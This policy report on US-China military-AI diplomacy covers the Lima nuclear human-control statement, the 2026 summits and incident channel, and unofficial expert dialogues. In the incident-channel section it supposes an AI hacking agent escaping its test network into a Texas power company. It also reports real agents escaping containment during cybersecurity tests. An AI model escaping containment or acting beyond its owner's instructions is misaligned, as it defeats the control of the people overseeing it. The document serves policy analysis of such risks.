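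In Europe, states could add AI to the Vienna Document, an agreement under which 57 countries, including Russia and the United States, exchange data on their forces and give notice of large exercises. New entries might list the types of uncrewed weapons each army has and where it keeps them. Visiting inspectors could count the weapons but not check their software. Any change also needs Russia's consent. In February 2022, Ukraine used the document to ask Russia to explain the troops on Ukraine's border, but Russia did not answer and invaded less than two weeks later.

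### A collision in the South China Sea

Suppose an American uncrewed survey vessel is sailing north at three in the morning, 60 nautical miles off Hainan, and a Chinese uncrewed patrol vessel approaches from behind and to its right.

Under the international collision regulations, a vessel that comes up from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam is overtaking and must keep clear. At a smaller angle the two are crossing, and the one with the other on its right must give way. The American software puts the angle at 24 degrees, treats the Chinese vessel as overtaking and holds its course. The Chinese software puts it at 21 degrees, treats the encounter as a crossing and also holds its course. Both programs react too late, and the vessels collide. The American vessel loses its radio link and drifts.

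An agreement based on Horowitz and Scharre's and Shugart's proposals, with an added rule on wreckage, would change what the two commands know:

| Stage | Without an agreement | With an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Before the collision | Each command sees a radar contact and may not know whether it has a crew | Both have given notice, and lights and radio broadcasts mark the vessels as uncrewed |
| First minutes | The Americans know only that the link is dead, which could mean an accident, jamming or capture. The Chinese have video but do not know whether the Americans meant to block their vessel | The American vessel broadcasts an agreed signal that it is out of control. Both commands know that nobody is aboard |
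| First hour | A Chinese warship heads for the wreck and a US destroyer heads there to stop it. Each captain guesses what the other intends | Duty officers speak on a direct line, and neither side touches the wreck until they have agreed what to do with it |
| Following weeks | Each government publishes its own video and blames the other | The two navies compare tracks in private, find the three-degree difference and agree on a wider margin |

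The benefit is greatest in the first hour, when captains have to act on guesses. Improvised signals can easily be misread, and agreeing on their meaning beforehand makes that less likely. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

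The agreement could still fail at several points. Washington might refuse to give notice before the voyage because that would look like asking permission to sail off Hainan, and Beijing might refuse to receive the notice because that would look like consent. China could also say after the collision that the American vessel should not have been there, and the talks would then be about the law of the sea instead of steering software.

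Neither side could prove that the collision was an accident, because tracks show where a vessel went but not whether a program or a remote operator steered it. A navy could therefore ram a vessel on purpose and blame the software. One such excuse might help both governments calm the situation, but a series of them would destroy the agreement's value.

The wreck would also be tempting to take, because it contains sensors and code. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew took an American underwater drone from the water off the Philippines and returned it five days later, by which time an engineer could have copied a good deal from it.

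A Chinese duty officer may not dare to answer the direct line before Beijing has decided what happened. The agreement would not apply if the second vessel belonged to a Chinese fishing company or to the Philippines, a US ally. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that actions by US allies may start a crisis between the United States and China, even over minor stakes.

After the 2001 collision, China and the United States had to deal with a dead pilot and 24 detained Americans. The loss of two uncrewed boats would leave them more time to talk, but the absence of crews also makes ramming less risky. Shugart expects that either side might set the rules aside in a serious crisis, because attacking an uncrewed vessel lets a government show resolve without killing anyone.

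## The US-China understandings on human control

The United States and China had been discussing AI for nearly three years when they agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. The best-known result of these discussions dates from November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed on a much broader principle of human control, covering all major military action, but China's account of their meeting does not mention it.

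### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI. Officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

The two delegations were poorly matched. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The mismatch reflected different aims. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that Beijing saw the talks, like earlier ones on climate, mainly as a way to stabilise relations, while Washington wanted to manage particular risks.

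Each government published a short account calling the talks constructive. The US said it had raised China's misuse of AI, while China said it had protested against US restrictions on its AI industry and that it wanted the UN to be the main forum for governing AI. Brookings writes that the meeting focused on military applications, though neither account mentions them.

The officials did not meet again before Biden left office. But on 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, he and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the US wording that Lonergan quotes. China's official summary included the same point. Unofficial experts from both countries had discussed the idea beforehand, and CNAS describes "a year of grinding diplomacy" between the governments. In mid-2026 the Lima statement was still the two governments' only concrete understanding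 on AI, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

### What the nuclear statement covers

A decision to launch nuclear weapons comes in the middle of a longer process. In the United States, the response to an apparent missile attack would run roughly as follows:

1. Satellites detect the heat of the launch, and radars later track the missiles.
2. Officers at a warning centre judge whether the attack is real.
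3. Advisers brief the president and present the options, each with its own targets.
4. The president chooses an option or decides not to fire.
5. Commanders transmit the order, and crews check its codes and launch.

Under the Lima statement, software may not take the fourth step, the decision to use nuclear weapons. It may carry out the first three, and could even recommend which cities or missile bases to hit. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between China and the United States, and the president may have less than ten minutes to decide after the warning centre makes its assessment. A leader with so little time would find it hard to reject a confident recommendation. The statement also does not prohibit software from taking the fifth step, transmitting the order or firing the missiles, because a human would already have made the decision.

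Biden and Xi did not specify when the human has to decide, or which human. A president could order in advance that missiles launch if sensors detected nuclear explosions in the capital, and then argue that a person had made the decision. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, came close to this. It monitored for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and a loss of contact with the leadership, and if it detected both, officers in a bunker received the authority to launch. Those officers were human, so Perimeter might satisfy the Lima statement even though a machine would have determined when they received that authority.

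China probably wanted the narrow wording, since it had objected in Seoul two months earlier to human control over actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. The Lima statement omits both "informing" and "executing".

### A cheap promise that nobody can check

Neither leader gave up anything he wanted by promising to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. A US president has sole authority to order a nuclear strike, and the Chinese Communist Party insists on its own command of the armed forces, so handing the decision to a computer would have reduced both leaders' power. China has also had little need for a faster launch, since it has long promised never to use nuclear weapons first and for decades kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles.

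The Pentagon reports that China is preparing some of its forces to launch on warning, before enemy missiles land. This posture leaves little time to examine the evidence, which makes AI more attractive for warning and advice. The Lima statement permits both uses.

No outsider can check compliance, because the relevant software runs inside each country's most secret networks, and inspecting it would reveal how to blind the system or cut it off. Evidence that emerged only after a launch would be of little use.

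The lack of inspections matters less here than it would for a limit on targeting software, because neither government gains from breaking the promise. The bigger weakness is that they have not agreed on what the promise means in practice. CNAS recommends moving the subject to working-level experts. They could discuss questions such as whether software may recommend a launch, and whether officers must look at the original sensor data before they brief the president. Both sides could answer these without describing their networks in detail. No such talks appear to have taken place, and none of the texts from the two leaders' 2026 summits appears to repeat the sentence on nuclear weapons.

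### What the other nuclear powers have promised

The United States, Britain and France made a broader pledge in 2022. Their joint paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty committed them to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. China objected to almost the same wording in Seoul. The pledge extends to the first three steps of the launch process, but each government decides which actions are "critical". In December 2024 the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not undermine the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

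In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, urged China and Russia to make a similar commitment. China made a narrower one in Lima. Russia does not appear to have made any public pledge about AI. Its published nuclear doctrine reserves the decision on nuclear use to the president. This amounts to human control in peacetime but leaves open what happens if the president is dead. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still in service. Moscow may prefer to keep its rivals uncertain about how the system works, because its purpose is to convince them that killing Russia's leaders would not prevent retaliation.

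A 2025 General Assembly resolution encourages states to explore together the dangers of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications. False or corrupted data, for example, could "poison" such a system and lead to a mistaken launch. The resolution, which Klare calls the Assembly's first attempt to address these risks, also calls on nuclear-armed states to act immediately to ensure that humans have ultimate control over the use of nuclear weapons. The First Committee approved it in November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it in December. Russia and the United States voted against it both times.

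### Why Washington accepted the principle in Lima and opposed it at the UN

The United States had already promised human control in 2022 and 2024, so it is very unlikely to have opposed the resolution in order to let computers launch missiles. The change of president partly explains the vote, since Biden made the Lima statement and Trump's delegation voted against the resolution. In 2024, under Biden, the United States and China had co-sponsored each other's Assembly resolutions on civilian AI. But Britain and France also voted against the nuclear resolution in the full Assembly, although they had made the 2022 pledge too and neither shares Trump's general hostility to UN governance of AI.

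A bilateral statement benefits any nuclear power because it can get a promise equivalent to its own. In Lima, the United States exchanged promises with China, whose missiles it fears. Most of the states that voted for the resolution have no nuclear weapons, so they could not offer an equivalent promise.

The two governments control what follows a bilateral statement, whereas the Assembly can return to a subject every year and add demands. Many of its members would like to use discussions of nuclear risk to press for disarmament. The United States also had difficulty with the resolution's scope, which covers AI throughout nuclear command systems and not only in the decision to launch. Scope is a weaker explanation for the British and French votes, given how broad the 2022 pledge was.

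These motives are partly guesswork. The US delegation's complaint about centralised control over AI concerned the general resolution on military AI, not the nuclear one.

### The summits of 2026

Neither the talks that began in Geneva nor the State Department post whose holder had helped lead them continued after the change of government in Washington. When Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, China proposed AI as an area for cooperation, but CNAS reports that nothing had followed by early May 2026. Later that month, at a summit in Beijing, the two leaders agreed to start intergovernmental talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

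The weekend before Xi's visit to Washington that September, Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. The Americans proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Lonergan reports that Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

Trump and Xi approved the plan. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", another exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for "SI incidents". China confirmed all three in a short Xinhua bulletin, *Urgent* (2026).

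The two governments used different names for the agreement's subject. Trump dislikes the word "artificial", which he thinks makes intelligence sound fake, and the White House announced that both sides would use "super intelligence" instead. The Chinese bulletin used "artificial intelligence" throughout. The difference could matter because most researchers use "superintelligence" for a future AI far more capable than people. An official who understood the term that way might not report a fault in an ordinary targeting program.

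In his talks with Trump, Xi called on both countries to "maintain human control over AI technologies", according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). The White House announcement of the dialogue and channel left this out. Bessent used similar language in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

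Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also rejected global regulation of AI. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication about AI's safety risks and for ensuring that AI "always remains under human control". He did not mention weapons or armed forces.

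Bessent went further the next day on the US television channel CNBC. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government included this agreement in a written statement after the talks.

| Meeting | In both governments' accounts | Only in the US account | Only in the Chinese account |
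|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Constructive talks about AI | Concern about China's misuse of AI | Protest against US restrictions; the UN as the main forum |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | – | – |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue with a round in November; an incident channel | The name "super intelligence" | Xi's call for human control over AI |
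| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A wish to reduce the risks of AI | Human involvement in major military action (Bessent, on television) | AI always under human control |

It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. The Korea Times took the promise to refer to the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the leaders kept it, because they discussed AI there. But testing methods are a subject for specialists, and by early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate session for specialists.

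### What "involved" and "major" would mean

Bessent described the agreement to CNBC in two ways. He said that humans must be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes and, more narrowly, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The US war with Iran would pass the narrow test because people planned the campaign and Trump ordered it, so a human was involved in launching the operation. It would pass even if nobody had looked at any of the 13,000 targets that followed.

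The narrow version also does not cover small encounters that could grow into a crisis. If an American drone near Taiwan fired on a Chinese aircraft without human approval, few people would call that single shot a major military operation, even though it could lead to one.

Taken literally, the broad version would cover that shot, as well as the guns and missiles with which both navies defend their ships. These systems have an automatic mode because an incoming missile may arrive before a sailor can approve each shot. Neither navy is likely to give that mode up. They could keep it only if a sailor who switched the system on an hour earlier counts as "involved", but by that standard a soldier who launches an autonomous drone is also involved in every attack it makes.

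Xi's formula is just as loose, and it also covers civilian AI. China has described autonomous weapons as acceptable if humans can suspend them at any time, so its forces could say that a drone with an off switch was under human control. The Pentagon could say the same of weapons that meet its standard of "appropriate" human judgement. Both governments can therefore endorse human control without changing any weapon, and there is no public sign that either defence ministry has changed its orders since Shenzhen. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

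Unlike Bessent's account, the Lima statement concerns a single decision, and both governments put it in writing. Bessent is a finance minister, so he does not command forces or write the rules for using them.

### What the incident channel would need

The channel is the most practical result of the 2026 summits, but the governments have published almost no details. Bessent wants either country to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the governments have not said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen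 after an alert.

Suppose a Chinese company is testing how well an AI agent can hack, and the agent escapes from the test network and enters the computers of a power company in Texas. US officials may take this intrusion from China into the electricity grid for preparation for war. Such an escape is plausible, because four American AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests, according to a summary of another CNAS report. A Chinese scholar has warned that people could mistake malfunctioning AI systems for deliberate attacks, according to a summary by AI Safety in China.

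Whether the channel would help depends first on what counts as an incident. A definition limited to weapons would leave out the Texas case, since a private company owned the agent. If every AI failure counted, important warnings could get lost among trivial ones. A workable definition might require that a system has acted outside its owner's instructions and that the effects could reach the other country or look like an attack. The Texas case meets both conditions, whereas a faulty diagnosis program in a Shanghai hospital meets only the first. The two governments would also have to agree on whether political content counts. Beijing might regard an American chatbot that spread banned material in China as a serious incident, while Washington would probably call it free speech.

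The Chinese government could not send a warning until it knew about the escape, so companies would have to report such events to it quickly. It would then need to know whom to contact. Bessent and He negotiated the channel, but they mainly manage economic relations, and neither can trace a hacking agent or recall a drone. Each end would need a technical specialist and an official who could reach the armed forces at once. The governments should also assign these jobs to permanent offices, since the Geneva talks ended partly because they depended on particular officials in one administration.

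A telephone number is not enough if nobody answers, as China's failure to take American calls in 2001 and 2023 suggests. The two governments could agree that the receiving office must acknowledge a message within half an hour and send a fuller reply within a day. A duty officer could send the acknowledgement without waiting for political approval, because it would admit nothing. Regular test messages, like those on the US-Soviet hotline, would show whether the other office was responding. The commitment to respond would be one of the few parts of the US-China understandings that either side could verify for itself.

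The last requirement is a way to protect secrets. To stop the agent in Texas, the Americans would need to know which addresses it was using, whether it was still receiving instructions and how to shut it down, but they would not need the model's code. However, the agent may have entered through a flaw in the power company's software unknown to anyone else. If China described the flaw, it would lose a possible hacking tool, and the United States could use the flaw against Chinese power companies before they had fixed it. China could therefore share the addresses immediately and describe the flaw once both countries had a fix. Both governments would also have to promise not to publish each other's warnings or treat them as admissions of guilt. Otherwise, officials might decide it was safer not to send them.

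As with uncrewed vessels, a government could still pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, though a record of earlier notices would make that excuse harder to repeat.

### The sceptics' case

Critics of these talks argue that diplomacy encourages Washington to accommodate Beijing, and that any agreement would restrain the United States more than China. CNAS, which supports the talks, acknowledges China's poor record and cites the 2015 cybersecurity agreement. In it, Xi and President Barack Obama promised that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. The security company FireEye found in 2016 that Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun about a year before the deal. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

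CNAS replies that the United States already has policies on military AI, so its diplomats can press China to behave responsibly without accepting new limits. Talks also let Washington warn Beijing how it would respond to particular actions, which can strengthen deterrence. If China refuses to take part or uses the meetings for propaganda, other countries will see that it was being unreasonable.

The reply is convincing on the nuclear statement. China could profit from stolen trade secrets, so it had a reason to break the 2015 agreement, but it would gain nothing by letting a computer start a nuclear war.

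The sceptics have a better case on autonomous weapons. Both armed forces want these weapons, nobody could check whether a human was involved in an attack, and Bessent's wording is loose enough to excuse almost anything. A US government that took the agreement seriously might hold its forces to a stricter reading than China applies to its own. That danger is small as long as the Pentagon treats its existing policy as sufficient, but then the agreement does not restrain China either.

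The incident channel poses less risk of one-sided restraint, because neither country has to give up a weapon to join it. The more likely problem is that China would stop answering during a dispute, as it has done with military contacts. The 2015 agreement also provided for a hotline, and it did not prevent the later quarrel over hacking. But an unanswered call would leave the Americans no worse off than having no channel, as long as they did not mistake silence for an admission of guilt.

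Some Chinese experts have similarly modest expectations. The scholar who warned about misread malfunctions considers a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and recommends narrow steps, such as joint exercises, shared terminology and communication about incidents. Such steps remain possible despite commercial rivalry. The leaders still discussed guardrails at the Shenzhen summit, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips.

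Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they did agree in Shenzhen on human involvement in military decisions, they could put it in a joint text there, and neither would give up much by doing so. If China declined, that would suggest that what Bessent described was more a conversation than an agreement.

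## Unofficial dialogue, from the test ban to AI

In April 2024, a group of American and Chinese experts reported agreeing that humans, not AI systems, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. This was also the main point of the nuclear statement Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in Lima seven months later. The group had been holding unofficial, or Track 2, talks since 2019. Participants in such talks often claim some credit for later agreements, as scientists did after the nuclear test ban of 1963. Outsiders find these claims hard to check because the talks are private and officials rarely say where they got an idea.

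### What unofficial talks can do

If a diplomat suggests a limit, the other side may hold her to it. But governments have "total deniability" over the results of unofficial talks, David Edelman says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the US-Chinese talks, adds that officials have little time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies on a single question.

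Unofficial experts can also compare what each side means by a term before diplomats have to put it in a text, and they can keep meeting when officials have stopped. The US-Chinese group held two rounds a year even when relations were at their worst, according to *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024).

Unofficial dialogue matters little unless its ideas reach someone with power. Some participants later take office. Jerome Wiesner, an American engineer, attended a meeting with Soviet scientists in Moscow in late 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser in January 1961. Others brief officials after each round or publish a draft that a government can use. Scientists can also build something and show that it works.

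### Pugwash and the test ban of 1963

In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists to meet and assess the dangers of nuclear weapons. Twenty-two scientists did so in July 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, which gave its name to a long series of conferences. Soviet scientists needed their government's permission to attend. This made American officials suspect them of repeating the official line, but it also meant that they could report to influential people in Moscow.

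The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were soon negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Other countries could detect an explosion in the air from its fallout, but an underground explosion shakes the ground much like a small earthquake. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union regarded them as spies.

In 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting worked out the "black box", which British Pugwash (2025) describes as a sealed box of instruments for monitoring tremors remotely. It would need no foreign crew on site, and the seal would show whether the host country had tampered with it. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept three automatic stations and two or three inspections a year. The Americans asked for eight to ten inspections, and later for seven, but the two sides never agreed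 on a number. In July 1963 they and Britain settled for a treaty that did not ban underground tests, so it needed neither inspectors nor black boxes.

British Pugwash says that the 1962 meeting and the international discussions that followed influenced the treaty. Rethinking Security's *Pugwash dialogue across divides* (2025) makes the same claim in the same words, so it adds no independent support. The treaty's content suggests that any direct influence was small, because the scientists had designed their box for underground tests, which the treaty still allowed. The United States and Britain had also proposed a ban that did not cover underground tests in August 1962, around the time the scientists met.

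The claim that the scientists had indirect influence is easier to defend. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), historians of Pugwash, take the distinction between direct and indirect influence from the scholar Jan Voorhees. Khrushchev made his offer only a few months after the scientists made their proposal. Years of meetings had also given advisers in both countries a common understanding of what seismographs could detect, which made the negotiations more practical even though they failed to produce a complete ban.

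The leaders still made the decisive choices. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and in July 1963 Khrushchev accepted the kind of partial ban he had rejected a year earlier. Public alarm over fallout had been growing since 1954, when the United States tested a 15-megaton bomb at Bikini Atoll. Von Hippel (2025), in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, argues that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged, and gives the 1963 treaty as his first example.

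Informal contacts also caused some trouble. In 1963 Khrushchev complained to Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who was carrying messages between him and Kennedy, that Americans had led him to expect that three inspections would be enough. He had persuaded his colleagues to offer three, and the American demand for more embarrassed him. A government can disown an unofficial hint, but a rival that has already acted on it may trust that government less afterwards.

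### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped his country's nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly because it doubted that anyone could verify a ban on underground tests. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's main test site. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, helped arrange the project with Yevgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who advised Gorbachev.

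That July, American seismologists installed their first instruments near Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site. They were studying how ground motion from an explosion differs from that of an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce stronger sideways waves. The high-frequency waves that help identify a small explosion fade with distance, so a station inside the country can pick up events that stations abroad would miss.

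The stations recorded chemical explosions and natural tremors, but no Soviet nuclear tests. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during each test. The project therefore did not prove that it could have detected a secret test, but it measured how well the local rock carried seismic waves and showed that Moscow would let American scientists work near one of its most secret sites.

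Supporters of a test ban in Washington could now point to working instruments. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest tests, as long as the Soviet Union did the same and accepted monitoring, but the measure never became law. In 1988 the two governments measured each other's explosions directly, and in 1990 they agreed on monitoring rules for a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests. The rules allowed seismic stations on each other's territory, and both countries then ratified the treaty.

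The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives scientists considerable credit for Gorbachev's decisions to stop testing and to admit foreign monitors. But Gorbachev was already looking for ways to end the arms race, and a different Soviet leader could have refused to let the seismologists in. The scientists did not persuade Reagan, and the United States continued testing until 1992.

### When unofficial talks succeed

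Evangelista argues more broadly that centralised and open governments respond differently to outside experts. In Washington, an expert can fairly easily find a sympathetic member of Congress, but many other people can block the idea. In the Soviet Union, few outsiders could reach the leadership, but an idea the general secretary accepted could become policy almost at once, and could be dropped just as quickly when the leader changed.

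In *Talking to the Enemy* (RAND Corporation, 2007), Dalia Dassa Kaye studied unofficial security talks in the Middle East and South Asia. She describes three stages in which participants come to understand one another, then spread their ideas among experts and journalists at home, and finally get those ideas to officials. The talks she examined did better at the first stage than at the other two.

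The available evidence is somewhat biased towards the optimists, because organisers publicise the talks that preceded an agreement, while failed ones often leave no trace. Ryan Hass, a former US official who helps to run the US-Chinese dialogue on AI, told Edelman that progress there had been "very jagged", with meetings that seemed to achieve nothing followed by sudden advances. If that is typical, one or two rounds are too few to judge a dialogue by.

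On Evangelista's account, China should resemble the Soviet Union. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly stresses the importance of a "green light from the top" in Beijing.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The longest-running public example of unofficial dialogue on military AI grew out of a conference at Tsinghua University in Beijing in July 2019. Researchers from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, asked Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, whether Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy would hold regular talks. Fu and John Allen, a retired US general who then led Brookings, launched the dialogue that October. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest, paid for it. The two teams had met 14 times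 by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

Members describe how the dialogue worked in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the transcript of a joint public event. The teams met in third countries, or online during the pandemic, and published nothing for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, one of the American founders, thinks the memos mattered most. If Americans believe that Chinese engineers don't understand the dangers, they have an excuse to cut corners to keep up, and vice versa. The memos made that excuse harder to use, at least among the people who read them.

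The teams first discussed autonomous weapons, including how the weapons identify targets and whether they can comply with the laws of war. They later took up AI in space and the deep sea, and language models that advise commanders. Because neither army had published many real cases, the teams invented their own. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote her scenarios so that nobody could tell whether the American or the Chinese system had failed. This let players discuss an accident without defending their own country. When they met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team.

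The two sides took turns proposing scenarios. Schneider found their choices revealing, because each team picked the dangers that worried it most. The exercises covered accidental attacks by conventional weapons, AI-generated disinformation and, earlier than she had expected, the use of nuclear weapons.

A working group also compared terms. Xiao and Zhu write that it reached consensus on 25 of them. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that each team produced its own glossary, so this consensus does not mean that they share 25 definitions. The first six entries they discussed set out how official bodies in each country defined terms such as "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who has taken part since the beginning, cites as an official precedent the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers published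 in 2022, after what she says were ten years of difficult talks.

Parallel definitions let an American negotiator look up what a Chinese colleague probably means, but they do not settle disputes. The Tsinghua researcher Dong Ting says the group discussed "meaningful human control" to map the two countries' differences, not simply to agree on a definition. In September 2026, after seven years of talks, one Chinese participant was still urging the two governments to define the term together.

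### Did the dialogue produce the nuclear statement?

Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden until 2023, went on to lead the American team. At the public event in January 2025, he said human control of nuclear launches was one of the points the teams had agreed on, and that they were "proud" that Biden and Xi had endorsed it. Forrest went further, saying the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".

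Forrest's version does not fit the dates. The teams published the glossaries in August 2024. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the November 2024 statement took more than a year to negotiate, so the governments had begun well before the glossaries appeared. In November 2023 a Hong Kong newspaper reported that Biden and Xi were about to promise limits on AI in the control of nuclear warheads, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). They made no such promise when they met, but the newspaper's report suggests that people were already discussing the idea.

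The idea also came up outside the dialogue. In 2021 a commission set up by the US Congress recommended that Washington seek such a commitment from China and Russia. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested it in Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024), calling it "not a huge sacrifice". The Pentagon had written the principle into its nuclear policy in 2022, when Kahl worked there. On the American side, the idea may therefore have passed from the government to the dialogue.

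The dialogue could have mattered more in Beijing. Sullivan writes that Chinese officials are wary of American proposals to reduce risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing with Washington would distance China somewhat from Russia. Those officials might have been reassured to know that well-connected Chinese experts saw no trap in the wording. They could have learned this from the dialogue, since Xiao and Zhu report that the two institutions invited official observers and sent summary reports to their governments. But neither government has published the reports or explained what it did with them. Sullivan calls Track 2 talks valuable but does not credit them with the statement.

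The available evidence therefore shows that the experts agreed on the principle before the leaders announced it and that both governments could have known this, but not that the leaders would have failed to agree without the experts.

An even weaker claim, made in Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, is that the dialogue helped lay the groundwork for the official Geneva meeting of May 2024. Four months before the meeting, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* gave advice on how to avoid a "ritual airing of grievances". The governments then sent mismatched teams, and Hass later called the meeting "shambolic". The organisers either did not receive the experts' advice or did not follow it.

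### The paired proposals of September 2026

Two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) set out an American plan and a Chinese one. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) summarises both.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wanted explicit bans on AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also proposed a shared definition of human control, a military hotline for AI incidents, and protection for energy, finance and healthcare.

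The two plans overlap most on attacks that nobody ordered. Suppose an American officer tells an AI agent to disable a Chinese air-defence network, and the agent spreads through a shared link into the network that carries nuclear orders. Both plans would forbid this, because no human had decided to attack nuclear command. But Chinese technicians would find hostile software in a nuclear network and be unable to tell whether anyone had sent it there. The Americans could explain over Jiang's hotline, but this would help only if they had noticed the mistake themselves and Beijing believed them.

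Sisson's rule would still let a human order such an attack, and Jiang's ban apparently would too. In an earlier written exchange with Xiao and other members of the dialogue, Kahl had suggested a broader promise that neither country would use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command. That would protect both countries better, but their armed forces would have to give up an option they may want in a war. Kahl also proposed that a human be required to authorise any use of weapons when the two forces meet in peacetime, and that the governments agree on ways to check that a voice or message on a crisis line is genuine.

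Neither government has publicly endorsed the paired proposals, but later in September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents that resembles Jiang's hotline. The dialogue may have helped, but CNAS had published a proposal in 2021 for an agreement on autonomous incidents, so the officials could have got the idea elsewhere.

Some experts doubt that these ideas suit AI at all. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told a Brookings audience in October 2026 that arms control was the wrong framework for now because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He preferred standards and guidelines. At the same event, Chan suggested that the two sides start with "selective sharing" about AI incidents, including those already in the news. Unofficial experts could begin sharing without needing a government's permission to release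 secrets, and this would supply some of the data that Lewis said was missing.

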